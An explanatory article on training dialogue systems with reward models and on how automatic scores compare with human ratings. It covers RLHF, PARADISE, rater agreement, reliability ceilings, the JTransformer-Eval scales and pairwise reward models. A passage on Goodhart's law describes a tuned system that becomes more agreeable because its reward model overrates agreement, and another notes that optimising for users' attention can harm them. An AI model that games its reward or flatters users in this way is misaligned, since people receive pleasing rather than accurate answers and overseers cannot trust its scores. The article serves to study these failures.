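# Optimising dialogue systems with reward models, and how automatic and human evaluations compare

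## What reward models and dialogue evaluation are

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person by voice or text. Most current systems use a large language model to write each reply based on the conversation so far. Developers can tune this dialogue model using a reward model, which they train to predict how people would rate a conversation or a reply. They adjust the dialogue model so that its output gets higher predicted ratings. Dialogue evaluation measures how good the conversations are, either by asking people or by computing a score without them. A reward model is therefore also an automatic evaluator. Whether tuning has improved a system depends on how closely the reward model's scores follow human judgement, and on whether they still do after the system has been tuned to raise them.

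### Why people rate whole conversations

A reply can be good by itself and still belong to a bad conversation. Suppose a woman tells a dialogue system that she has just moved to a new city and knows nobody there. The system answers that moving can be lonely and asks how her first week went. When she says she has joined a choir, it replies that singing sounds like fun and that it has never tried it. She writes about the rehearsal, the concert on Friday and her nerves, and it answers "That sounds great", "I hope it goes well" and "I understand how you feel". Near the end she asks about its weekend, and it contradicts its earlier reply by mentioning its own choir practice on Sunday.

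Each of those lines would pass if a rater saw it only next to the message before it. Over the whole exchange, though, the system contradicts itself about singing and, after its opening question, offers nothing to keep the talk going. A rater needs to see the complete conversation (a session, made up of single utterances or turns) to mark it down for that. Researchers therefore collect impression scores, which are ratings of a whole session on one quality, such as empathy or trust. However, a single score for the session does not show which replies raised or lowered it.

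### From ratings to a tuned system

The process starts with people rating conversations they have held or read. A reward model is trained to predict those ratings, developers optimise the dialogue model against the predictions, and an evaluation compares the tuned system with the original. If the result disappoints, people can rate the tuned system's conversations to start another round. Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) completed one round in Japanese in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*. They used conversations that people had already rated to train a language model to predict twelve impression scores, tuned two chat models against its output, and evaluated the resulting replies with both the reward model and human evaluators.

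This kind of tuning is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a numerical reward for its output rather than from a correct answer to copy. People cannot rate every reply a model generates during training, so a reward model usually learns from a limited set of human ratings or comparisons and then scores replies in the raters' place. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judgements come from a model, commonly a language model prompted to score or compare replies. These labels are used loosely, so knowing whose judgements the reward model learned from is more informative than the label. Yoshida and colleagues, for example, call their method RLAIF, although their reward model learned from human ratings and would fit most descriptions of RLHF.

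Three techniques for using the reward appear often in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) lets the dialogue model generate replies during training, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the dialogue model in limited steps towards replies that scored well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. It uses no reward model during training, though one may have chosen the preferred reply beforehand. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the dialogue model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

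All of these shift the system's output away from what the original model would have written, and researchers measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over replies drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of how much more probable each reply has become:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

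Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* ranges over the possible replies, π₀ is the original model and π is the tuned one. The divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the original model chose between two replies with equal probability and the tuned model picks one of them nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero if tuning changes nothing and 0.69 if the tuned model always gives the same reply. The divergence matters because the reward model learned from a particular set of conversations. As the divergence grows, the reward model more often has to score replies unlike those the raters saw.

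### Measuring agreement with people

Before anyone optimises against a reward model, they need to know how well it reproduces human ratings on conversations outside its training data. The common measure is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 to 1. Take five invented conversations, rated by people and scored by a reward model on a scale from 0 to 10, with ranks counted from the lowest:

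| Conversation | People's rating | Reward model's score | Rank, people | Rank, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 6.5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 7.0 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two columns of scores lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. With *h* for the human ratings, *m* for the model's scores and bars for their averages, it is

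$$r=\frac{\sum (h-\bar h)(m-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (h-\bar h)^2\,\sum (m-\bar m)^2}}=\frac{6.5}{\sqrt{20\times 2.5}}\approx 0.92$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks, so only the order counts. The reward model swapped C and D, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The two coefficients can differ much more than they do here. If the model had given the five conversations 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 9.4, the order would be perfect and Spearman correlation would be 1, but Pearson correlation would fall to 0.78 because the first four scores are nearly equal.

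Both measures ignore the level and spread of the scores. The reward model in the table gives an average score of 6, while people give an average of 5. Its scores range from 5 to 7, while theirs range from 2 to 8. Neither difference lowers either coefficient. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the model can rank conversations, but weak evidence that a 6 from the model means the same as a 6 from a person. The correlation is also measured only on the conversations in the sample, and tuning produces different ones.

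### PARADISE and satisfaction as a reward

Researchers were predicting user satisfaction from the course of a conversation long before language-model chatbots existed. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T addressed how to compare spoken systems that do the same job in different ways. Their example was two train-timetable services, one that confirmed each detail with the caller and one that continued unless the caller objected. An earlier comparison had found that the first service succeeded more often but took about twice as long, and it offered no way to decide which difference mattered more.

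PARADISE lets users' own satisfaction decide. Callers carry out set tasks and then fill in a questionnaire. Task success, κ, is the rate at which details such as the departure city come across correctly, adjusted for the matches that chance would produce. Costs, written *c*, are quantities to keep low, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. Linear regression then finds the weights α and *w* with which the following formula comes closest to the satisfaction ratings:

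$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(c_i)$$

The function 𝒩 puts all the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a worked example with invented data for sixteen callers, the cautious service had better task success, 0.83 against 0.66, but its calls averaged 27 repair utterances against 10. Repairs had a weight of 0.78 and success a weight of 0.40, so the less successful service had the higher overall score, though the difference was not statistically significant. Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction for new calls without another questionnaire. Walker and colleagues urged caution about applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks.

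Later results supported that caution. The formula in the invented example accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reported 55% on real conversations with a system named TOOT, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.74 between fitted and actual satisfaction. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), a formula fitted to novice users failed to predict the ratings of experienced users of the same system. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) still describes the framework as a widely used baseline.

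A formula that predicts satisfaction can also serve as a reward. Walker applied this idea to ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000), which followed *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* by Walker, Fromer and Narayanan (1998). First, 73 people made 219 calls while ELVIS chose at random among several ways of leading the conversation, summarising a folder and reading messages. A PARADISE regression on those calls explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction. It gave positive weights to task completion, speech recognition and the rate at which the system rejected an utterance as not understood, and a small negative weight to interruptions by the caller. Walker then used the formula's score for each call as the reward for the call's final state, and a learning algorithm passed that value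 back to the choices that had led to that state.

The positive weight on rejections is odd, since it gives the higher score to the call with more rejections when two calls are otherwise alike. It did no harm here because ELVIS could not choose when to reject an utterance. The learned strategy was to lead callers step by step, and six new users tried it. Their satisfaction averaged 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, against 27.5 in the training calls, a difference that just reached significance (p = 0.047). Part of that gain came from dropping the weaker option, since the training calls in which ELVIS had led the caller already averaged 28.9. The new calls also took longer, 369 seconds against 312, so the change would have scored worse under a reward based only on speed.

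Questionnaires are hard to collect from people who call with real needs, so *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) used expert judgements instead. Three experts had rated every turn of 200 calls to a bus information line on a five-point scale of "interaction quality", which is related to user satisfaction but steadier. A classifier learned to predict the rating from features of the call such as the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the system had repeated its question. For a conversation of *T* turns with a final predicted quality *iq*, the reward was −*T* + 5(*iq* − 1), whereas the conventional reward was −*T*, plus 20 if the task succeeded.

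Task success does not measure how well the conversation went. In one call, a system trained on the conventional reward recommended a restaurant, but only after repeating its welcome message and asking about the price range three times. The classifier gave the call the lowest rating.

In simulation, training on predicted quality raised predicted quality in almost every case. Task success mostly held steady without speech errors but sometimes fell when errors were added. In a hotel-search task with a 15% error rate, the success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.66 even though predicted quality, the score used for training, rose from 2.69 to 3.21. Ultes and colleagues also trained a restaurant system on conversations with recruited people. The system trained with the predicted-quality reward matched the success rate of the one trained with the conventional reward, and its users reported slightly higher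 satisfaction.

### Three jobs for one score

An automatic score can serve three purposes. As a training signal, it determines which replies the optimiser makes more likely. As a development check, it helps developers choose among versions and settings, perhaps dozens of times, so it has to use few resources. As a final evaluation, it supports the claim that the new system is better than the old one.

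Problems arise when the same score is used to train a dialogue model, select a version of it and report the final result. Every score differs from true quality by some error, and optimisation raises the sum of quality and error without distinguishing between them. Suppose a reward model overrates replies that agree with the user. Training makes the dialogue model more agreeable, the development check selects the most agreeable version, and the final results show a gain. None of these steps can reveal the mistake because they all use the same score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

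Later work on interaction quality shows how easily the jobs of rewarding and evaluating a dialogue system merge. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, built a neural network to replace the 2017 classifier and found that the usual test for such models was too lenient, because parts of the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data. When whole conversations were held out, the older method's average recall over the five rating levels was 0.44, compared with the published 0.55. The new network reached 0.54, and human raters reached 0.69.

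Ultes then trained simulated systems using the network to supply the reward. Across five tasks with a 15% error rate, their predicted quality was 3.20, compared with 3.02 for systems trained on task success, and the success rates were nearly equal at 0.91 and 0.92. However, the same network produced the 3.20 estimate. The old classifier could have provided a second estimate, but Ultes reports its scores only for systems trained on task success or on the classifier itself. Even that check would have been imperfect, since both estimators learned from the same 200 calls and may share errors. Ultes acknowledges that no people tested the new systems and relies on the 2017 trial to argue that they would have fared similarly.

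Walker's email experiment used the formula as the reward during training and evaluated the result with questionnaires from new callers. Yoshida and colleagues only partly separate training from evaluation. They use their reward model both to train the system and to measure its success automatically, so any evidence that people would notice an improvement has to come from their human evaluation.

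## Collecting human ratings of whole conversations

A reward model learns whatever its training ratings contain, including the raters' habits and mistakes. Researchers therefore must decide who rates the conversations, whether they rate single replies or whole conversations, and whether they give a number, choose between two conversations or mark specific faults. Each decision affects the cost of the ratings, how well raters agree, and how small a difference between systems researchers can detect.

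### The person who chatted or an outside reader

The person who held a conversation knows what they wanted from it and whether they enjoyed it. Outside readers have only the transcript, but several of them can rate the same one, so researchers can measure how much they disagree. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared ratings from participants and outside readers. Forty-six students held 400 conversations of about thirty turns with four chatbots and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including consistency, emotional understanding and overall quality. Then 32 paid annotators, eight other students and three chatbot developers rated transcripts of the same conversations.

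Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same conversation the same score. Finch and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the usual version for numerical ratings, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same conversation, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one rater is harsher than another. If one person rates four conversations 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Pearson correlation is 1 but alpha is 0.71.

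Agreement was low. For overall quality, alpha between the students who had chatted and each outside group was 0.23 for the annotators, 0.28 for the other students and 0.34 for the developers. Two annotators reading the same transcript reached only 0.29 with each other. On emotional understanding, where the person in the conversation should have the greatest advantage, the annotators agreed with the students who had chatted (0.24) about as well as with each other (0.26). Most of the disagreement seems to come from people judging chat differently, whether or not they took part in it.

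The developers agreed better among themselves, at 0.61 for quality, although that figure rests on 25 conversations and three people. They also saw larger gaps between the chatbots than the other groups did. Finch and colleagues measured each gap as an effect size, the difference between two chatbots' average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. The other groups' effect sizes on the rating scales rarely differed from one another by more than 0.2, whereas the developers' often differed from the rest by more than 0.4. Finch and colleagues therefore advise against using developers to predict how ordinary people would rate a chatbot. They prefer outside readers for more factual qualities such as consistency, on which the annotators and outside students gave the most similar comparisons of the chatbots.

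Recruitment also limits who can rate the conversations. Many students had been willing to talk to a chatbot, but few wanted to read other people's conversations. After several months, the outside students had rated 228 of the 400 conversations and the developers had rated 177. Because a reward model needs hundreds or thousands of labels, chat partners and paid annotators are more practical raters.

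### Rating each reply or the whole session

Rating a whole conversation takes only one judgement. Rating each reply shows where a conversation went wrong, but it takes much longer, and the scores do not add up to an overall impression in any simple way.

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had the same people rate individual replies and whole conversations. Paid workers exchanged six messages each way with a chatbot, marked whether each reply was engaging, humanlike or interesting, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers then used a regression to predict the final rating from the marks on individual replies. Later replies generally had larger weights, which suggests a recency bias in which people may rely on what they remember best. A reward model trained on the final ratings could learn the same weighting and give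 too much credit for a good ending.

Early replies can also be misleading on their own. In another part of the study, workers saw one reply from each of two models at every turn and continued the conversation with the reply they preferred. The model that Smith and colleagues expected to be better had little advantage in the first turn or two, which were mostly greetings. When they compared the 2.7-billion-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot with the 90-million-parameter version, the larger model did very poorly on the first reply. It opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often, and the workers may have expected a greeting.

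### Scales, pairwise choices and fault labels

Numerical scales are easy to explain and give every conversation a label that a reward model can learn to predict. But raters interpret the numbers differently, and scores can shift over time. Smith and colleagues found that their scores depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were online, so they had to run all four models simultaneously.

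Pairwise choice avoids differences between harsh and lenient raters, since even a harsh rater has to prefer one of the two. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), evaluators read two complete conversations side by side and choose between the chatbots. Earlier pairwise tests compared single replies, which was cheap but could not show whether a chatbot repeated itself later in the conversation. Because the wording of the question also matters, *ACUTE-EVAL* tested several phrasings and kept those on which evaluators agreed most, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

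The conversations can also come from a chatbot talking to itself. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used evaluations of this "self-chat" for some choices of model and settings, and kept conversations with people for the final stage. Self-chat removes the need to recruit chat partners, but nobody in the conversation can react to the chatbot as a user would.

Smith and colleagues compared five ways of asking people whether the larger BlenderBot was better than three alternatives. One alternative was the same model without a minimum reply length, one was the much smaller version, and one had the same size but no fine-tuning on dialogue. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the larger, fine-tuned BlenderBot won when the question was which chatbot people preferred:

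| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the small model | Against no dialogue tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Mark on each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Scale from 1 to 5 for the session | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best in every case. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference in length is easier to see when two conversations are side by side, and that a senseless reply is more obvious to someone taking part in a conversation than to someone reading it afterwards. The single-model scores worked well except when the models differed in reply length.

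These percentages measure sensitivity only if the larger BlenderBot really was better. For the two methods that work reply by reply, Smith and colleagues also picked the turns and the counting rule that separated the models most clearly, so those rows may somewhat overstate the methods' sensitivity. The first column gives reasons both for and against training a reward model on pairwise choices. These choices showed a preference for the chatbot with longer replies, and a model trained on such choices could learn to reward length for its own sake.

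Researchers can ask annotators whether a reply has a particular fault, rather than how good it is. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, introduced ABC-Eval, in which annotators mark each reply for sixteen behaviours, including contradicting itself, ignoring the user and responding without empathy. In the first pilot, annotators tracked four to nine behaviours at once, and agreement between them (alpha) was 0.18. In the second, with one to four behaviours per task, alpha rose to 0.49. The second pilot also had a larger share of postgraduates, which may explain part of the gain, but among postgraduates alone alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. In the full study, annotators first worked through three practice conversations with corrections, and only those who made few mistakes on the last one could continue.

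Using the same 400 conversations as in their comparison of rater groups, Finch and colleagues tested how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could tell apart at the 5% significance level, with 32 conversations per chatbot. The last column below averages their counts over all the scales or labels in each method. The costs assume pay of $20 an hour and cover all 400 conversations, which the pairwise method groups into 200 pairs:

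| Method | Median minutes per task | Estimated cost | Chatbot pairs told apart, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight scales for the session | 2.8 | $374 | 2.25 |
| Eight pairwise choices between sessions | 4.4 | $290 | 0.75 |
| Eight scales for every reply | 19.9 | $2,658 | 3.25 |
| Sixteen behaviour labels for every reply | 25.6 | $3,414 | 3.31 |

Annotating with the reduced set of behaviour labels that Finch and colleagues recommend took 15.2 minutes. Labels have the clearest advantage for specific faults. Marking self-contradictions distinguished five pairs of chatbots, whereas rating each session for consistency distinguished two and choosing the more consistent conversation distinguished one. Annotators also agreed more on most behaviour labels than on the scales or pairwise choices. The label for replies that violate common sense was among the strongest predictors of the chat partners'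 ratings of overall quality, though none of the eight scales covers common sense.

The pairwise method did much worse in Finch and colleagues' study than in Smith and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different chatbots and conversations of different lengths, about thirty turns in one and twelve in the other, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a new system. Pairwise results also changed more than scale ratings when a different group did the rating. Finch and colleagues conclude that a scale for the whole session may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and that behaviour labels are better for identifying a chatbot's faults. The session scale is also useful for training a reward model because it gives one number per conversation in under three minutes.

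### The ceiling that noisy ratings set

Disagreement between raters limits how well any reward model can appear to perform. Suppose that each rating *h* is the sum of the conversation's true quality *t*, meaning the average that a very large group of raters would give it, and an error *e* that is independent of *t* and of other people's errors. The reliability ρ of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

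$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Two independent ratings of the same conversation then have a correlation of ρ. Now let *m* be a reward model's score, and suppose the model cannot predict the error in an individual rating. Its covariance with the rating equals its covariance with true quality, but the rating has a larger variance than true quality does. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

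$$\mathrm{corr}(m,h)=\mathrm{corr}(m,t)\,\sqrt{\rho}\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho}$$

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a reward model that matched true quality perfectly would correlate with them at only about 0.77.

Alpha is a reasonable estimate of reliability when raters are about equally strict. On that basis, the paid annotators' alpha of 0.29 for overall quality gives a ceiling of 0.54, and the developers' 0.61 gives 0.78. Averaging several ratings of each conversation raises the ceiling, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of an average of *k* ratings is

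$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Using five annotators per conversation raises 0.29 to 0.67 and the ceiling to 0.82, at five times the cost. Developers with a fixed budget have to weigh this against collecting single ratings for five times as many conversations.

A low correlation with noisy ratings therefore does not prove that a reward model is poor. If its correlation with the annotators' single ratings were 0.5, its correlation with true quality could be 0.5 divided by 0.54, or about 0.93. The inequality can also show that a correlation is suspiciously high. A correlation of 0.9 implies a reliability of at least 0.81, and if two people rating the same conversations agree much less than that, the model is probably predicting something besides shared judgements of quality. For example, when chat partners do the rating, their own messages are part of the model's input, so a model trained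 on conversations with the same people could learn to recognise those who tend to give high scores.

### Reliable averages from unreliable ratings

Averaging ratings over many conversations reduces the effect of errors in individual ratings. If the errors are independent, the error in an average of 100 ratings is typically a tenth of the error in a single rating. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) based an evaluation on this in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each of them to talk with six chatbots about topics they chose themselves. After sending a chatbot at least ten messages, the worker used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much they agreed with each of seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot kept repeating itself.

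Ji and colleagues made one of the six chatbots deliberately bad. It gave random replies from its training data, with some of the words in each reply replaced by words from another conversation. They then tested whether each worker had rated this chatbot significantly lower than the other five, and discarded the ratings of anyone who had not. A more common check uses conversations that experts have judged to be good, but a careless worker can pass it by giving everything a high score. A worker who did that here would fail, because the bad chatbot would score as high as the others. The test also allows for honest differences of opinion, because it compares each worker's ratings only with that worker's other ratings.

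Next, Ji and colleagues standardised each worker's ratings by subtracting that worker's average and dividing by their standard deviation, which made scores from harsh and generous raters comparable. They then averaged the standardised scores for each of ten systems: five kinds of chatbot, each with and without a persona (a short description of the character it was to play).

The researchers ran the whole procedure twice. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed the check, which left between 101 and 114 conversations per system. In the second, 139 of 248 passed. The ten systems' overall averages in the two runs correlated at r = 0.969. For single statements, the correlation ranged from 0.65 (whether the chatbot was obviously a machine) to 0.96 (fluency).

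This figure measures agreement about systems. The experiment could not show whether two people would give the same conversation the same score, because each worker rated only their own conversations. Ji and colleagues also compared pairs of workers who had talked to the same set of chatbots. Among workers who passed the check, the correlation between two workers' ratings was most often between 0.6 and 0.7, while among those who failed, almost any value was about equally likely. For a reward model that has to score individual conversations, the noise is much closer to that in individual workers' ratings than to that in the averages.

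The system-level correlation of 0.969 between the two runs partly reflects how different the ten systems were. In the first run, the best averaged 0.53 and the worst −0.24. For the six best systems alone, the correlation falls to about 0.82, and the second- and third-placed systems swap places between runs. Ji and colleagues also tested every pair of systems for a significant difference at the 5% level, and the results matched across the two runs for 82% of the pairs. A developer comparing a tuned model with its original is usually comparing two similar systems, which are harder to tell apart.

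One run cost less than $250, but workers received $0.99 for six conversations that took about 40 minutes in total. At $20 an hour, the rate Finch and colleagues used for their estimates, the conversations in the first run would have cost about $3,400.

### Twelve overlapping scales in JTransformer-Eval

The ratings behind Yoshida and colleagues' reward model come from JTransformer-Eval, a collection of 1,600 Japanese conversations between people and a chat model called Japanese-dialog-transformer. Each session has 32 turns and begins with a message from the system, which also brings the conversation to a close at a set point. For every session there are ratings from 0 to 10 on twelve statements, which in paraphrase are:

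| Scale | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agency | The system spoke from its own point of view |
| Attentiveness | It was interested in me and made an effort to talk |
| Consistency | What it said was coherent and free of contradictions |
| Ease | Keeping the conversation going was easy |
| Empathetic | I could empathise with what it said |
| Emotion | It seemed to have feelings |
| Enjoyability | I enjoyed the conversation |
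| Humanness | It talked naturally, like a person |
| Personality | I could sense its character |
| Respeak | I would like to talk to it again |
| Topic | It seemed to have something it wanted to talk about |
| Trust | I felt I could trust what it said |

Yoshida and colleagues describe the raters only as human annotators, but questionnaire statements about enjoying the conversation or wanting another one suggest that the raters were the chat partners themselves. They do not report inter-rater agreement, so it is unknown how reliable these scores are and how well a reward model trained on them could predict them. A high score for Empathetic means that the person could empathise with the system, not that they felt the system understood them.

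The scales overlap heavily. In a Japanese paper on the same experiment, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025), *LLMを用いた対話印象評価による対話システム学習とその分析*, report correlations of 0.8 or more among Respeak, Humanness, Ease, Enjoyability and Empathetic. A correlation of 0.8 means that a straight-line prediction from one scale accounts for 64% of the variance in the other. Some of the remaining 36% is rating error. If each scale had a reliability of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between the underlying qualities would be

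$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8\times 0.8}}=1$$

and the two questions would measure the same thing.

The errors are probably not independent, though, because one person presumably answered all twelve questions about a session in one sitting. Someone who liked the conversation, or was in a good mood, may have given higher scores throughout. The correlations cannot show how much of the overlap comes from qualities that really occur together and how much from a general impression that affects every answer. Yoshida and colleagues think the five scales contribute to an overall impression, and suspect that every scale implicitly includes how natural the system sounds.

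Either explanation weakens a claim to have optimised one quality separately. If enjoyability and Empathetic scores have a correlation of 0.8, a conversation one standard deviation above average in enjoyability is on average 0.8 standard deviations above average on Empathetic. A reward model trained on Empathetic ratings can therefore learn to reward almost anything that makes a conversation pleasant. If the tuned system then scores higher on Empathetic, it may have become more agreeable in general. To support the narrower claim, researchers would have to rate the tuned system on the other scales too and show that the target score rose by more than its correlation with them would predict.

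Some scales overlap less than this. In Ji and colleagues' first run, the systems' average scores for "interesting" and "fun" correlated at 0.99, but those for staying on topic and avoiding repetition correlated at only 0.12. One kind of chatbot stayed on topic fairly well but was among the most repetitive, while another drifted off topic but repeated itself least, so the two questions measured different faults. Finch and colleagues found that scales for the whole session added less distinct information about overall quality than ratings or behaviour labels for single replies. Questions about observable behaviour seem more likely to isolate one quality than questions about how the conversation felt.

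### User reactions as a cheaper source of labels

Users also give implicit feedback when they thank a system, complain, rephrase a question, leave or come back the next day. These signals take almost no effort to record once a system has users, and they come from people who have their own reasons for talking to it. Smith and colleagues mention conversation time and the share of users who return as possible proxies for how engaging a chatbot is.

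Users' reactions are hard to interpret. A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it or that they cannot get an answer. PARADISE counted a higher number of utterances against a timetable service, whereas the developer of an entertainment chatbot might count it in the chatbot's favour. Many satisfied users say nothing, and people who give up on a system stop providing data. Users may also want things that conflict with the researchers' goals, and optimising for users' attention can harm them.

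A user's next message is easier to interpret. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, turned this idea into a reward, although they used a language model in place of real users. They wrote lists of positive reactions, such as thanks for following an instruction, and negative ones, such as a complaint that the answer makes no sense. They then calculated how probable the model considered each reaction after a given reply. With *x* for the conversation so far, *y* for the reply, and *F*⁺ and *F*⁻ for the lists of positive and negative reactions, the score is

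$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f\in F^+}\ln p(f\mid x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f\in F^-}\ln p(f\mid x,y)$$

A reply gets a high score if thanks are more likely to follow it than complaints. Zhang and colleagues calculated this score separately for understanding, engagement and following instructions, using ten positive and ten negative reactions for each, and averaged the three results. To create training pairs, they sampled several replies to a prompt and used the highest-scoring one as the preferred reply and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected reply.

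Zhang and colleagues report that, across twelve benchmarks, the score matched strong reward models trained on large sets of human or GPT-4 judgements. Training on the resulting pairs raised the win rate of one small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 4.45 percentage points on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares the answers. However, nine of the twelve benchmarks contain only single-turn prompts, and the quality studied was helpfulness, so the results are weak evidence of how people judge a whole conversation. The results also do not show that real reactions make good labels. The researchers considered using conversations with real users to improve the model that predicts reactions, but judged such data noisy and expensive to clean, and instead had GPT-3.5 rewrite existing written feedback as if a user had said it.

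Implicit signals are therefore easy to collect but may take work to use. A team can check a signal on its own system by asking a sample of users for explicit ratings and measuring how well the signal predicts them, much as PARADISE fitted its weights to questionnaires. If the signal predicts them well, the team can use it to estimate ratings for unrated conversations, and repeat the check when the system or its users change.

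## Training a reward model to predict the ratings

Developers can use a set of rated conversations to train a model that predicts ratings for new ones. Scores on a scale suit a model that predicts a number, while choices between two replies suit a model that only has to rank replies. Developers can also prompt a language model to write a judgement and take the score from that, and then they need human ratings only to check the result.

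### Predicting a score from 0 to 10

Yoshida and colleagues gave their reward model the conversation so far, the system's reply and one of the twelve scales, and trained it to output a score from 0 to 10. They built it from a language model, which converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers that also depends on the tokens before it. Normally a language model uses these vectors to calculate the probability of every possible next token. Yoshida and colleagues added a linear layer that produces a single number instead. If *v* is the vector, usually the one for the last token, the predicted score is

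$$\hat s = w\cdot v + b$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* along with the language model itself. The quantity it reduces is the mean squared error between the predictions and the human scores *s*:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat s_i-s_i)^2$$

Suppose people gave three conversations Trust scores of 3, 6 and 8, and the model predicts 4, 5.5 and 6. The errors are 1, −0.5 and −2, their squares are 1, 0.25 and 4, and the loss is 5.25 / 3 = 1.75. The third conversation accounts for about three quarters of the loss, so it has the most influence on the next adjustment. Always predicting the average of the three scores would instead give a loss of 4.22.

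Training with squared error also pulls predictions towards the middle of the scale. If similar conversations receive a 4 half the time and an 8 half the time, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 6, even though nobody gave that score. For a well-fitted model, the standard deviation of the predictions equals the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between predictions and ratings. If that correlation is 0.45, the predictions have less than half the spread of the human ratings.

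Yoshida and colleagues divided the data into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. If they divided it by session, the sets would hold 1,280, 160 and 160 conversations. At twelve ratings per conversation, the training set would hold 15,360 ratings, and ten passes through it in batches of 128 would give about 1,200 adjustments to the model. They kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation set. This limits overfitting, in which a model fits details of the training conversations that do not carry over to new ones.

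A single model predicted the ratings on all twelve scales. This uses less memory than twelve models, and ratings on one scale can help the model predict ratings on a related one. However, the loss does not directly measure whether the model distinguishes the scales. If people's answers mostly follow a general impression of the conversation, a model can achieve a low loss by predicting that impression for every scale.

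### Learning from choices or written judgements

Reward models for RLHF more often learn from choices between two replies to the same message. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, describe the standard method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that a person prefers reply *y*₀ to reply *y*₁:

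$$P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The loss for each pair is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the reply the person preferred. If the two replies score 1.5 and 0.5, the model gives the first a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred that reply and 1.31 if they preferred the other. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 in either case.

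A reward model trained on pairwise choices learns only from the difference between two replies' scores, so adding 5 to both would change nothing. Its scores therefore have no meaning on a scale from 0 to 10, and developers cannot safely compare scores for replies to different messages. The advantage is that a rater's strictness has no effect, because the rater only chooses the better of two replies.

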